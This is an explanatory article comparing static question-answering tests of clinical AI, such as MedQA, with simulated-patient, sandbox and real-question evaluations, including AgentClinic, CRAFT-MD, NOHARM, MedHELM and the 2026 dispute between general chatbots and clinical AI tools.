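# Evaluating Clinical AI with Simulated Patients, Simulated Hospitals and Monitoring in Use, Instead of Static Question-Answering Tests

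## What is being proposed, and what would it replace?

Clinical AI systems are programs that carry out or support parts of a doctor's work, such as taking a history, suggesting a diagnosis or planning treatment. Most recent ones are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce language. Developers have tested them mainly with exam questions, such as those in MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Such tests are static, meaning that the model receives all the information at once and returns a single answer for scoring. A growing number of researchers want to test medical AI in ways closer to clinical work. They would have it interview patients and act inside a simulated hospital, check what it learns from experience, and monitor it after a clinic starts using it. Jack Gallifant and Danielle Bitterman brought these ideas together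 in "Humanity's Next Medical Exam", an editorial published in the journal NEJM AI in November 2025.

The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors in the UK, publishes a practice case for its practical exam, *A sample OSCE station*, that shows how the two approaches differ. The candidate is told only that James Horton, aged 45, has called about a pain in his head. In eight minutes on the telephone, the candidate must find out where the pain is, how long it lasts, what sets it off and what other symptoms come with it. The candidate must also ask about medicines, injuries, alcohol, diet and sleep, notice what is worrying Mr Horton, identify migraine as a possible diagnosis and recommend what to do. A role player who knows the condition answers whatever the candidate asks.

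A written question about the same man would start roughly where the phone call ends. It might state that a 45-year-old has bouts of throbbing pain on one side of the head, with nausea and a dislike of bright light, no injury and no regular medicines, and then offer five diagnoses. In a short written case like this, called a vignette, someone has already asked the questions and picked out the facts that matter. The GMC's examiner marks data-gathering, clinical management and interpersonal skills, but a vignette can test only part of clinical management. Shreya Johri, a doctoral student at Harvard Medical School, makes the same complaint about AI testing in Harvard Catalyst's *How good are AI clinicians at medical conversations*. She says that exam questions set out the facts concisely, often in medical terms that make the diagnosis easier, and that real consultations are messier.

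### How doctors are assessed

Medical regulators noticed the limits of written exams long before anyone tested an LLM, so they added other kinds of assessment. Under the UK's Medical Licensing Assessment, medical students must pass both a written test of applied knowledge and a practical exam. Doctors who qualified abroad sit an equivalent pair, PLAB 1 and PLAB 2. PLAB 1 has 180 multiple-choice questions (GMC, *External Examiner Report*, 2023) and is meant to test how candidates apply knowledge to patients rather than how well they recite facts (GMC, *What is the PLAB 1 exam?*). PLAB 2 has 16 scenarios of eight minutes each (GMC, *What is the PLAB 2 exam?*).

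The practical part is an Objective Structured Clinical Examination, or OSCE. Candidates move between timed stations, and an examiner scores each encounter against a list of criteria. Many stations have a patient actor, a trained person who plays a patient from a script and whom medical schools call a "standardized patient". University College London (UCL) runs twelve ten-minute stations, and the GMC's *Medical Licensing Assessment (MLA)* (2024) describes how the marking works. Each station carries 40 marks, divided among domains that vary with the task. The patient actor awards some of these marks, and the examiner separately gives an overall judgement of the candidate. UCL sets the pass mark by borderline regression. For each station, it fits a line relating candidates' marks to the examiners' overall judgements and finds the mark that corresponds to "borderline". Candidates must also pass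 55% of the stations, so a few excellent performances cannot make up for failing most of the rest.

An OSCE still assesses a student's performance on only one day. Before UCL students may sit it, they must pass a portfolio of workplace assessment, which includes supervisors' reports and observed long histories and procedures. Newly qualified doctors then work under supervision. After that, UK doctors have an annual appraisal and must renew their licence, normally every five years, through the GMC's revalidation process.

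An undated review of the test for overseas doctors, which the GMC published, found the written part consistently reliable and recommended work on the reliability of the practical part, the OSCE, for instance through more or longer stations. An exam is reliable if a candidate would get much the same result with different questions and examiners. A test of 180 questions with fixed answers is understandably more reliable than one of 16 conversations marked by examiners.

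The United States no longer has a national objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). The sponsors of its licensing exam suspended Step 2 Clinical Skills, which used patient actors, in May 2020 because of the pandemic, and planned to bring back an "appreciably better" exam within 12 to 18 months. By January 2021 they had dropped the plan, according to USMLE (2021). They kept computer-based case simulations in a later part of the licensing exam, but said these did not replace Step 2 Clinical Skills. American medical schools run their own OSCEs. Karen Mitchell of the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) thought the decision removed a duplication, but said in the AAFP's *Sponsors End USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam* that the quality of the schools' exams varied.

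Medicine offers no obvious precedent for abolishing written exams. Britain set a practical exam alongside its written one, and the United States kept its written exams when the national practical exam lapsed. Medical training does, however, give a reason not to read too much into an LLM's pass. A person who sits a licensing exam has usually spent years on wards under supervision, and the exam checks only one component of what they should have learned there, whereas an LLM with the same score has had none of that experience.

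Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, make this point with an imaginary job applicant, "Dr. A.I.", who has excellent exam results and wants to join a medical practice. They recommend working out which abilities the job needs and then choosing a format that can measure each one. A written knowledge test can't measure empathy, for example, but a tester could have a chatbot talk to an actor playing someone who has just received tragic news. Psychologists call such an ability a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is meant to measure. Sun and colleagues also warn that these constructs come from research on people and may not carry over to machines. This warning applies to OSCEs for AI as much as to exam papers. An examiner who sees a student take one good history can reasonably expect the next to be decent as well,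 but experiments are needed to find out how far that inference holds for an LLM.

### The editorial and the study behind it

Gallifant and Bitterman propose interactive interrogation, experiential learning in sandboxes, and continuous learning in real use. These correspond loosely to a doctor's objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), supervised placement and career-long review.

A breast cancer study by researchers at Google and Houston Methodist Hospital, published in 2025 after a preprint the year before, prompted the editorial. The preprint, *Exploring Large Language Models for Specialist-level Oncology Care* (Palepu, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024), tested AMIE, Google's research system for diagnostic conversation. Three breast oncologists wrote 50 synthetic cases, 30 of untreated patients and 20 of patients whose disease had progressed despite treatment. Each case contained the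 key information that a hospital's cancer team would have when choosing a treatment. AMIE, two internal medicine trainees, two first-year oncology fellows and two experienced general oncologists (attendings) answered the same questions about each case. They summarised the case, said whether the patient needed surgery, treatment before or after it, or genetic testing, and suggested psychosocial support. AMIE drafted each answer, searched the web, criticised the draft using what it found and revised it. Breast cancer specialists scored the answers with a 19-question rubric, a list of criteria for judging open-ended work.

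The share of favourable ratings on five of the criteria gives the flavour of the results:

| Criterion | AMIE | Internal medicine trainees | Oncology fellows | Attendings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary has all necessary information | 96% | 9% | 84% | 100% |
| Plan follows standard of care | 75% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Surgical plan | 91% | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| Genetic testing | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
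| Plan is not harmful | 76% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

AMIE beat both groups of trainees on most questions about treatment and fell short of the attendings throughout. The rows of zeros and hundreds should be read with some caution, because each group consisted of two doctors, one specialist rated each of their answers, and the study treated the attendings as the standard of comparison. AMIE led both groups of trainees by 76 percentage points on whether a plan was harmful, but specialists who rated the same AMIE answers agreed only to a limited extent on this question. The fellows had also only just started their specialist training. AMIE ran on PaLM 2, a model from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

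The study's design matters more than its ranking for the argument about exams. The answers were open-ended and experts marked them, which makes the study much richer than MedQA. But it was still a static test, because AMIE received every case complete. It did not have to notice that a scan was missing or draw a symptom out of a reluctant patient. Palepu and colleagues did produce sample conversations between AMIE and doctors or patients, but these were illustrations and were not scored. They also note that the cases included no return visits and no plans that had to change because a treatment proved too toxic. They recommend that later studies follow the same patients over time.

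### Three phrases with two meanings each

"Interrogation" can mean that the AI questions a patient, as the candidate questions Mr Horton, or that an examiner questions the AI. In the second case, as in an oral exam, the examiner may ask the AI to defend a diagnosis, or change a fact to see whether its answer changes. The first tests whether the system can collect information and the second whether its reasoning is sound, and a system could do well at one and badly at the other. Both are interactive tests, in which the model has to ask questions or take actions over several turns. Most of the work on AI uses the first sense. Because patient actors are expensive, researchers often substitute a simulated patient, a language model instructed to play a patient from a case file. The examiner is often also a language model, called an LLM judge, which scores another model's output, so software can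 fill all three roles in a single exam.

"Sandbox" is a software term that regulators have borrowed. A clinical sandbox is an isolated software copy of a clinical setting in which an AI can act without affecting real patients. It would normally include a copy of the electronic health record (EHR), the system where a hospital keeps patients' notes, results and orders. The AI works there as an agent, taking a series of actions such as ordering a blood test, reading the result and prescribing. Tests in a clinical sandbox cannot show how staff and patients respond to a system. *Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education* also uses the word in the software sense, but its sandbox is for medical students, who would try out AI tools on synthetic records and watch how the tools fail. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which a regulator lets a product be tried under special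 conditions, which may include use with real patients. Admission to such a scheme is not evidence of the product's ability.

"Experiential learning" complicates evaluation because the same sandbox can be used to train an AI and to test it. If an AI practises on a hundred simulated admissions and then does better on the same hundred, it may simply have memorised them. To show that it learned something general, the tester needs held-out cases, which are cases the system did not learn from.

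"Continuous learning" can mean that the model itself changes. Machine learning researchers speak of continual learning when a system improves from a stream of new cases without losing earlier abilities. The term can also mean that the model stays fixed while the people responsible for it learn, by tracking its errors and then correcting, restricting or withdrawing it. In either case, an exam result may stop being a good guide, because a model that updates itself every week soon differs from the one that passed, and a fixed model can fall behind as medicine changes. Palepu and colleagues give the example of anthracycline chemotherapy, which was once standard for HER2-positive breast cancer (tumours with high levels of a particular growth-promoting protein). Concern about side effects led doctors to replace it with equally effective treatments that patients tolerate better, but a model with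 old textbooks in its training data could go on recommending it. Drift is any change over time in patients, practice or the model that alters a system's performance.

### What would justify replacement

Adding the new tests to the old ones is fairly easy to justify. The new tests only need to expose some failures that matter to patients and that exam questions miss, and to produce scores consistent enough to act on. For example, a hospital would find it useful to know that a system with a high MedQA score rarely asks about allergies, whether or not it kept using MedQA.

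Replacing the old tests would require much more. The new tests would have to catch what the old ones catch, but sixteen conversations cover far fewer conditions than 180 questions, so a system with a dangerous gap in its knowledge could pass because the gap never came up. Automation may help, since software can run thousands of simulated consultations where a medical school can afford a dozen stations. But the simulation's scores would then have to predict how the AI performs with real people better than exam scores do. If simulated patients are more articulate or more forthcoming than real ones, the test measures skill at talking to language models. The grading would also have to be repeatable, which the GMC's experience suggests is hard even with trained examiners.

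Test cases also need to be kept secret. UCL keeps candidates in quarantine between the morning and afternoon sittings, without electronic devices, so that nobody can pass on the cases. LLMs learn from very large bodies of text, which may include published tests. Sun and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem for conversational and observational formats, because they have no standard answers to leak. They seem right about answer keys but too hopeful about case files. Palepu and colleagues released all 50 of their cases with the correct assessments, which helps other researchers but means that later models may have been trained on them.

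Sun and colleagues want to keep benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models, and improve them with statistical methods from human testing, such as estimating each question's difficulty separately from the ability of whoever answers it. Monitoring in use, the third part of Gallifant and Bitterman's scheme, cannot replace testing before adoption. It produces evidence only once the system is in use with patients, so a hospital still needs some other basis for deciding to adopt it.

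## What do static question-answering tests miss, and what do they still show?

MedQA became the usual test for medical LLMs largely because it was easy to get. It contains 61,097 questions and answers from the licensing exams of the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, calls medical exams the lowest-hanging fruit because anyone can easily compile, download and run them. She and her colleagues argued in NEJM AI in February 2025 that such tests distract from evaluating the tasks LLMs would really do. Critics make several separate complaints about static tests, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

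### Scores near the ceiling

Google's 2023 model Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). OpenAI's o1-preview reached 96%, according to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025). *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) puts the best scores at about 99%.

The leading models now score so close to the maximum on MedQA that the test can no longer rank them. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro the same 500 MedQA questions, and the models scored 96.2% and 94.6%. The researchers could not distinguish this eight-question difference from chance. Models are also nearing the top of harder tests. According to epocrates, Brodeur and colleagues wrote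 in Science in April 2026 that LLMs "have eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning".

### Memorised questions and other shortcuts

A model may also score well by recalling answers from its training data. Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions and answers appear in that data. MedQA has been public for years, so some contamination is likely, but outsiders can rarely inspect the training data to check.

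Researchers can compare a model's scores on old and new material. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *LiveClin*, using questions written from published case reports. GPT-5 got up to 45.0% of cases right when the reports came from before its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Its score was nearly 10 percentage points lower on later reports. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to contamination and outdated medical knowledge, but the comparison can't separate the two. Memorised answers make a test misleading, whereas outdated knowledge is a real clinical weakness that the test has correctly detected. The size of the drop also doesn't carry over to MedQA, whose questions have been online for much longer.

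Models can also reach the right answer in ways that wouldn't work in a clinic. Gong and colleagues note that the multiple-choice format leaves room for educated guessing and pattern recognition, and only three of the knowledge tests they reviewed ever accept "insufficient information" as an answer. To look for shortcuts, a tester can reorder or replace the answer options, or remove information the model should need. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, cite several studies that removed such information. Models scored highly on licensing questions and imaging tests after researchers had removed the images, and some confidently described images they hadn't been given.

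Wu and colleagues are fairly relaxed about this because they think most of the useful information in such questions is in the text. They may well be right. A written history often makes a diagnosis obvious, and a model can legitimately work it out from the history. But its score is then very little evidence of whether it can read a scan.

### Facts that someone else selected

A vignette gives a model facts that someone has already selected. The most direct way to measure how much this helps is to compare two versions of a case, one that supplies the facts and one that makes the model ask for them. Gong and colleagues cite such an experiment, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% in conversation.

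A static format can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes a 2026 study in Nature Health that led to headlines saying ChatGPT Health had underestimated 52% of emergencies. The researchers had made the model choose one option after a single message, without asking questions. A member of OpenAI's health team replied that about 85% of the underestimates came from one scenario. When OpenAI reran the cases and let the model respond freely, it asked for more information in over 80% of the worrying cases. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but a group at Macquarie University also concluded that the headline rate depended heavily on the format.

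Models do not always do badly when information is scarce. Brodeur and colleagues gave a model the records of 76 emergency department cases at successive stages. At triage, when the least was known, the model named the correct diagnosis or something close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0–55.3% for the doctors. But staff had decided what to write down, so the study does not show that the model could have obtained the information itself.

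Gong and colleagues cite a review of 761 evaluation studies, only 5% of which used data from real patient care. Real health records contain contradictions, gaps and local shorthand that an exam writer would remove. The exams also don't ask a model to summarise a consultation, draft a prescription or reply to a patient's message, and Raji and her colleagues add that tests built on doctors' knowledge under-represent what nurses and other staff know. Patients' own questions are missing too. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which doctors judged 5–13% of chatbots' answers to real patient questions unsafe.

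### What an exam score measures

Most of these complaints concern construct validity. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) object that developers make bold claims about clinical reasoning based on exam questions that nobody has shown to measure it. Alaa and colleagues point out that a licensing exam checks that a person has the baseline knowledge needed before starting to practise.

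One can test this objection by checking whether models that do well on MedQA also do well on tasks closer to clinical work. Wu and colleagues built such a comparison into NOHARM, a test of harmful advice. They started with electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient, and changed details to keep the patients anonymous. They chose 100 cases across ten specialties and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Three doctors rated each action on a nine-point scale for how much it would help or harm the patient. A model reads the case and writes a plan, then software matches the plan against the rated actions and counts both harmful recommendations (errors of commission) and failures to recommend something important (errors of omission).

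In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is two weeks away. GPT-5.5 gave a strong answer, in which it cancelled the dose, brought in her oncologist and referred her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a weaker one, in which it went ahead with the infusion, more slowly and with preventive drugs.

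In the first version of the study, from December 2025, the worst of 31 models gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors. Always offering only reassurance would have caused potential severe harm in about 29% of cases. The best model beat ten internal medicine doctors by 9.7 percentage points on the safety score. The harm percentages describe what could happen if someone followed the plan exactly, not how often patients were injured.

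Wu and colleagues describe the link between safety and existing benchmarks as moderate, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.64 for GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. A correlation of 0.64 accounts for about 41% of the variation between models. MedQA scores had no significant correlation with safety or with the completeness of the plans. Of the three measures, they correlated only with restraint, a tendency to avoid care of doubtful value (0.51).

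This is good evidence against using MedQA to decide which leading model is safest, but weaker evidence that medical knowledge is unrelated to safety. When most models score in a narrow band near the top, their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with safety, even if knowledge matters a great deal.

### The review of 39 benchmarks

Gong and colleagues provide the broadest figures on the supposed gap between medical knowledge and practice. They searched four databases up to August 2025 and found 39 medical benchmarks, classing 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as hybrids. Leading models scored 84–90% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam and 45–69% on practice tests. They conclude that success in exams does not translate into clinical competence, and that these systems should not yet work autonomously.

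The comparison can't support that conclusion by itself, because the percentages measure different things. The 60% for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, is a score against doctors' rubrics. The 69.67% for MedAgentBench is the share of 300 tasks completed in a simulated record system, and the 45.82% for DiagnosisArena comes from cases in leading medical journals. Gong and colleagues say that the tests were too varied to pool and that their ranges are not pooled estimates.

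The review's sorting is also doubtful. Its practice group includes MedQA-SWE, which consists of questions from the Swedish licensing exam, and Medbullets, which has questions in the style of the American one. The group also includes CSEDB, a set of 2,069 open-ended clinical questions, on which the review reports top scores of 0.912 for safety and 0.861 for effectiveness. Both scores are far above the 45–69% range, and the safety score is hard to reconcile with the review's statement that models achieve only 40–50% on safety.

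LiveClin consists entirely of multiple-choice questions, yet the best of 26 models got only 35.7% of cases right. Its cases average 4.7 questions each. If a case counts only when every answer is correct, a model that gets 80% of single questions right would score about 35%. Difficulty and scoring rules can therefore produce a gap as large as the one in the review, even if the test still measures knowledge rather than practice. The experiment that moved from written cases to conversation is better evidence for the review's claim, because it comes much closer to changing only the format.

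### What cheap tests are good for

Multiple-choice tests have fixed answers, so a computer can mark them without clinical experts, as the medical AI researcher Qiao Jin points out. Anyone can rerun the same questions on a new model the day it comes out and compare the results with last year's. Jonathan Chen, a hospital doctor at Stanford and one of the researchers behind NOHARM, defends benchmarks in general in Palmer's *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (2026). He argues that they are quick enough to roughly keep pace with the technology and that the alternative is "just a guess and a vibe and a heuristic", though he does not consider them conclusive.

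Static tests also still detect missing knowledge. The MedHELM researchers tested three small models that a clinic could run on modest hardware, including MedGemma, which Google built for medicine. The three scored between 19% and 41% on Medbullets, where guessing among five options would give about 20%. On a test of medical calculations, such as working out a risk score from a patient's notes, they scored between 1% and 9%. These results are enough to show, without simulated patients, that the models should not answer such questions unaided.

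A low score is thus much more informative than a high one. A model cannot prescribe safely without knowing which drugs interact, however well it interviews patients, but even with that knowledge it may fail to ask what a patient is taking. A static test is therefore a sensible first filter, provided that the questions were not in the model's training data.

### Attempts at repair

LiveClin deals with contamination by replacing its questions. Wang and colleagues plan to update it twice a year, and the current edition draws on case reports published in the first half of 2025. One AI agent turns each report into three to six questions, each with ten options. The questions follow the patient from the first assessment to long-term management, revealing new findings as they go. A second agent criticises the questions until they are accurate and hard enough, a third removes flawed ones, and doctors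 then check the rest. The doctors' checks took 239 people 1,772 hours and cost about $42,000, which is low for 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions.

Senior doctors (chief physicians) did best. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored slightly higher than attending physicians, who are two ranks below chief physicians. These results call for some caution because o3 also wrote and screened the questions, and because doctors tend to publish case reports about unusual patients. The model also never chooses what to find out next, because the question supplies it.

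MedHELM widens the range of work under test. Its designers listed 121 tasks, checked the list with 29 clinicians, and assembled 37 evaluations to cover the 22 groups into which the tasks fall. Twelve of the 13 new evaluations use health records, and 14 of the 37 datasets are private, which keeps them out of training data. The researchers run other people's models on the private data themselves and publish only the scores. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 scored as follows:

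| Type of work | Range of scores across models |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Supporting clinical decisions | 0.63–0.77 |
| Helping with medical research | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

Each row averages different tests with different scoring, a weakness shared with the 39-benchmark review. Comparisons between models on the same row are safer than comparisons between rows. Coverage is thinner than the total of 121 tasks suggests, because 15 of the 22 groups have only one evaluation each. Still, a hospital that wants help with billing codes can learn from MedHELM that all nine models were poor at them, which it could not learn from MedQA.

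NOHARM goes furthest in using real clinical questions, and its July 2026 version includes a check for contamination. Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. They then deliberately contaminated two systems, giving one the published cases and expert recommendations in its instructions and training the other on them. Both were nearly perfect on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models under evaluation showed that pattern. The same version adds ten variants of each case, with changes that specialists had judged irrelevant to the right advice, for a total of 1,100 items.

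Like the others, NOHARM is a static test. The model gets one message and gives one answer, whereas a specialist who receives a written consultation would often look through the patient's chart. The researchers added details to some cases so that they could be answered from the message alone. Their automatic grader also often counts a step as omitted when the plan implies it but does not state it.

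### General models against clinical tools

A dispute in the summer of 2026 showed how much these problems matter in practice. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are AI products for doctors that look up medical literature before answering, which their makers present as safer than relying on a general chatbot. Vishwanath and colleagues, a team led from NYU Langone Health, set out to test that claim.

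A preprint from December 2025 compared general models with clinical AI products on 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, and the general models scored higher. Nature Medicine's reviewers were not satisfied, and one complained in the journal's *Peer Review File* that both tests were public and the study had no unseen questions. OpenAI also made HealthBench, the model that graded the HealthBench answers, and one of the models tested. The researchers typed questions into the clinical products' websites by hand but used a programming interface for the general models, so hidden settings might explain some of the difference.

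The team responded by replacing the single grader with three models from different companies. They also added a third test of 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT during their work. Twelve doctors, who did not know which system had produced which answer, rated the replies from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The table shows the preprint's results on the public tests alongside the ratings from the final version, which used newer general models.

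| System | MedQA (preprint) | HealthBench (preprint) | Doctors' real questions (final version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 96.2% | 97.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini | 94.6% | 90.5% | 3.62 |
| Claude | 91.4% | 87.7% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% | 3.17 |
| Google's AI search summaries | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

Nature Medicine published the study on June 12, 2026, and OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. The company said that the general models had already seen the public questions and answers, and that HealthBench rewarded style, with one answer losing 20% for lacking a particular email header. It also accused the team of an undisclosed conflict of interest, because NYU was developing its own clinical AI. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required (Spichak, *Generalist Versus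 Specialist*, 2026). UpToDate's owner objected that the sample was small, that others could not reproduce it, and that the study lacked a rigorous standard for correct answers.

OpenEvidence's complaint about contamination is fair, but Kucharski points out that a year earlier the company had itself announced that its product was the first AI to score 100% on the US licensing exam.

OpenEvidence also approached another group of researchers, who produced a rival study within two weeks. Doctors compared answers to more than 600 questions that OpenEvidence's users had asked, and this time they preferred OpenEvidence to three general models on all five measures. The company supplied the questions and paid the doctors. Jean Feng, the lead author, told Palmer that the choice of questions and the scoring design might explain the opposite result. The NYU doctors tended to write short queries, while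 OpenEvidence's users tended to write much longer ones.

NOHARM's July update provided a third comparison, covering four clinical products, including OpenEvidence but not UpToDate. They made potentially severe errors in 2.9–5.4% of cases, against 8.9–24.6% for the general models, and the differences among the four were not significant. One company asked for a second attempt because it had been updating its system during the first, and Wu and colleagues reported both results. There was again a dispute about exposure to the questions. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026) quotes OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objecting to "re-tests" for AIs "with perfect memories".

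The NYU team's MedQA and HealthBench results are weak evidence, given the risk of contamination and OpenAI's part in HealthBench. The test with real questions is stronger evidence, and two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, thought it the most convincing part of the study. The questions were not public, the raters were blinded, and all twelve raters ranked the general models above the clinical tools. But the test covered only 100 questions from one hospital system, the gap was less than half a point on a four-point scale, and Ghassemi suspects that fluent, conversational answers had an advantage. The systems also did not differ significantly in how often doctors flagged harmful content or invented facts. The study therefore shows only that doctors rated the general models' answers somewhat higher on the sort of short question NYU's doctors ask. The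 other two studies give good reason to expect a different ranking with longer questions, or with a score that penalises dangerous omissions.

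## How does a test built on a patient interview work?

A test designer turns a written case into an interview by dividing its facts among different players, so that the model under test has to ask for them. In one invented case, a 41-year-old woman has had dull headaches with nausea for three weeks. They come on in the evenings and at weekends and clear up when she is at work. Her husband gets them too. Nobody has serviced the couple's old boiler for years, and she does not smoke. Her temperature, blood pressure and neurological examination are normal, and a fingertip oximeter gives an oxygen reading of 98%. A blood test shows carbon monoxide bound to 16% of her haemoglobin.

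A model that reads all this should have no trouble diagnosing carbon monoxide poisoning. For an interview, the designer might divide the same facts like this:

| Who holds the facts | What they hold |
|---|---|
| The model under test, at the start | A 41-year-old woman has come about headaches |
| The simulated patient | Three weeks of dull headaches with nausea; better at work; husband has them too; old boiler; non-smoker |
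| Whoever supplies examination and test results | Normal temperature, blood pressure and neurological examination; oxygen reading 98%; carbon monoxide on 16% of haemoglobin |
| The marker | Carbon monoxide poisoning |

Suppose the model asks how long the headaches have lasted and what they feel like, and the patient describes a dull ache on most evenings for three weeks. She confirms that she feels nauseous with it. She reports no fever, injury, weakness, vision problems or history of migraine. When the model asks about stress, she says work has been busy. The model then requests her temperature, blood pressure, neurological examination and oxygen reading, finds them all normal, diagnoses tension headaches and advises her to rest at home.

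Each of those questions was reasonable, but the model never asked whether anyone else at home was ill, so it had no particular reason to order the blood test that would have settled the diagnosis. The oxygen reading was also misleading, because an ordinary fingertip oximeter cannot distinguish haemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide from haemoglobin carrying oxygen. If the test scores only the final diagnosis, this model gets zero, as would a model with no knowledge of carbon monoxide poisoning. To distinguish these two failures, a tester has to read the conversation or give the same model the complete vignette.

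### AgentClinic

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) divides each case among four language models in much this way. The doctor is the model under test, and it starts with a short brief, for example to evaluate a patient with chest pain and palpitations. The patient model is given the symptoms and history but not the diagnosis. The measurement model holds the examination findings and test results and releases them when the doctor orders a particular test. At the end, the moderator model gives a yes or no judgment on whether the doctor's diagnosis is the same disease as the correct one. The doctor normally has 20 turns, and each question or test order uses one.

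The main set contains 215 cases from MedQA. GPT-4 turned each exam question into a case file, and the researchers checked the files by hand. The study appeared in April 2026 but tested models from 2024 and earlier, so the scores below are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

| Doctor | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 58.3% |
| Three physicians | 54% |
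| GPT-4 | 51.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5% |

The human score is nearly useless as a baseline because it comes from only three physicians, and its margin of plus or minus 28.5 points includes the scores of eight of the eleven models in the study. Oddly, GPT-4o did worse than two older models, GPT-4 and even GPT-3.5. MedQA scores only weakly predicted the results. On a second set of cases, built from real hospital records, Claude 3.5 scored 42.9% and GPT-4 scored 34.0%.

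The number of turns allowed in the interview affects the score a good deal. GPT-4 got about 52% of cases right with 20 turns, 38% with 15 and 25% with 10, partly because it often reached the end of a short interview without naming a diagnosis. Its accuracy also fell with more than 20 turns, to 48% with 25 and 43% with 30. Schmidgall and colleagues suspect that it struggled with the longer conversation.

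The choice of model to play the patient may also affect the score. As the doctor, GPT-4 scored 52% when another copy of GPT-4 played the patient, 48% when GPT-3.5 did and 46% when Mixtral did. With 215 cases, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance could account for these gaps. But a real effect is plausible, because GPT-3.5 patients tended to repeat the doctor's question back as a denial, whereas GPT-4 patients more often added something new. One GPT-4 patient, asked about recent infections, mentioned several colds and a stomach bug. In the invented case, a talkative patient might mention her husband's headaches without being asked, which would help a careless doctor reach the diagnosis. Schmidgall and colleagues recommend testing each doctor model against several patient models, though this doesn't settle whether any of them behave like real patients.

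The researchers also compared a sample of GPT-4's interviews with the original exam questions and found that it had obtained 67% of the relevant facts on average. The figure was 72% when the diagnosis was right and 63% when it was wrong. That difference is smaller than one might expect if missing facts explained most of the errors, but a simple count gives every fact equal weight. In the invented case, a model could collect nine of ten facts and still get the diagnosis wrong because it missed the tenth.

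An interview also lets testers change how the patient and doctor behave. Schmidgall and colleagues wrote instructions for 23 biases. In one, the patient has read about cancer online and is convinced of having it. In another, the doctor is influenced by a recent similar case. GPT-4 lost at most four points, while Mixtral fell from 37% to 29% on average when the doctor had cognitive biases. GPT-4 seemed resistant partly because it sometimes declined to act out the bias, including in 25 of 215 conversations testing gender bias.

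### CRAFT-MD

AgentClinic hides the facts, limits the turns and removes the answer options that MedQA provides, so a drop from the MedQA score could come from any of these changes. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, separated some of these changes with a test called CRAFT-MD. The fall from 82% to 62.7% that the review of 39 benchmarks cites comes from this test.

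They took 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 of them from MedQA, and gave each to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-v2-7b and LLaMA-2-7b in four forms. The first was the plain vignette. In the second, the model interviewed a simulated patient and was told to keep asking until confident of the diagnosis. The third gave it only the patient's opening description, with no follow-up questions. For the fourth, a language model condensed the finished interview into a single paragraph that read like a vignette but contained only what the patient had revealed. The researchers ran every form both with four answer options and without any. GPT-4 scored as follows:

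| What GPT-4 received | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Complete vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Full interview | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| Summary of the interview | 66.9% | 27.2% |

The other three models also did worse in interviews than on vignettes. With multiple-choice options, GPT-3.5 fell from 65.7% to 46.7%, Mistral from 63.7% to 42.6% and LLaMA-2 from 39.5% to 31.9%. The pattern held on 100 new skin cases that the researchers wrote and kept private, so memorised exam questions can't be the whole explanation.

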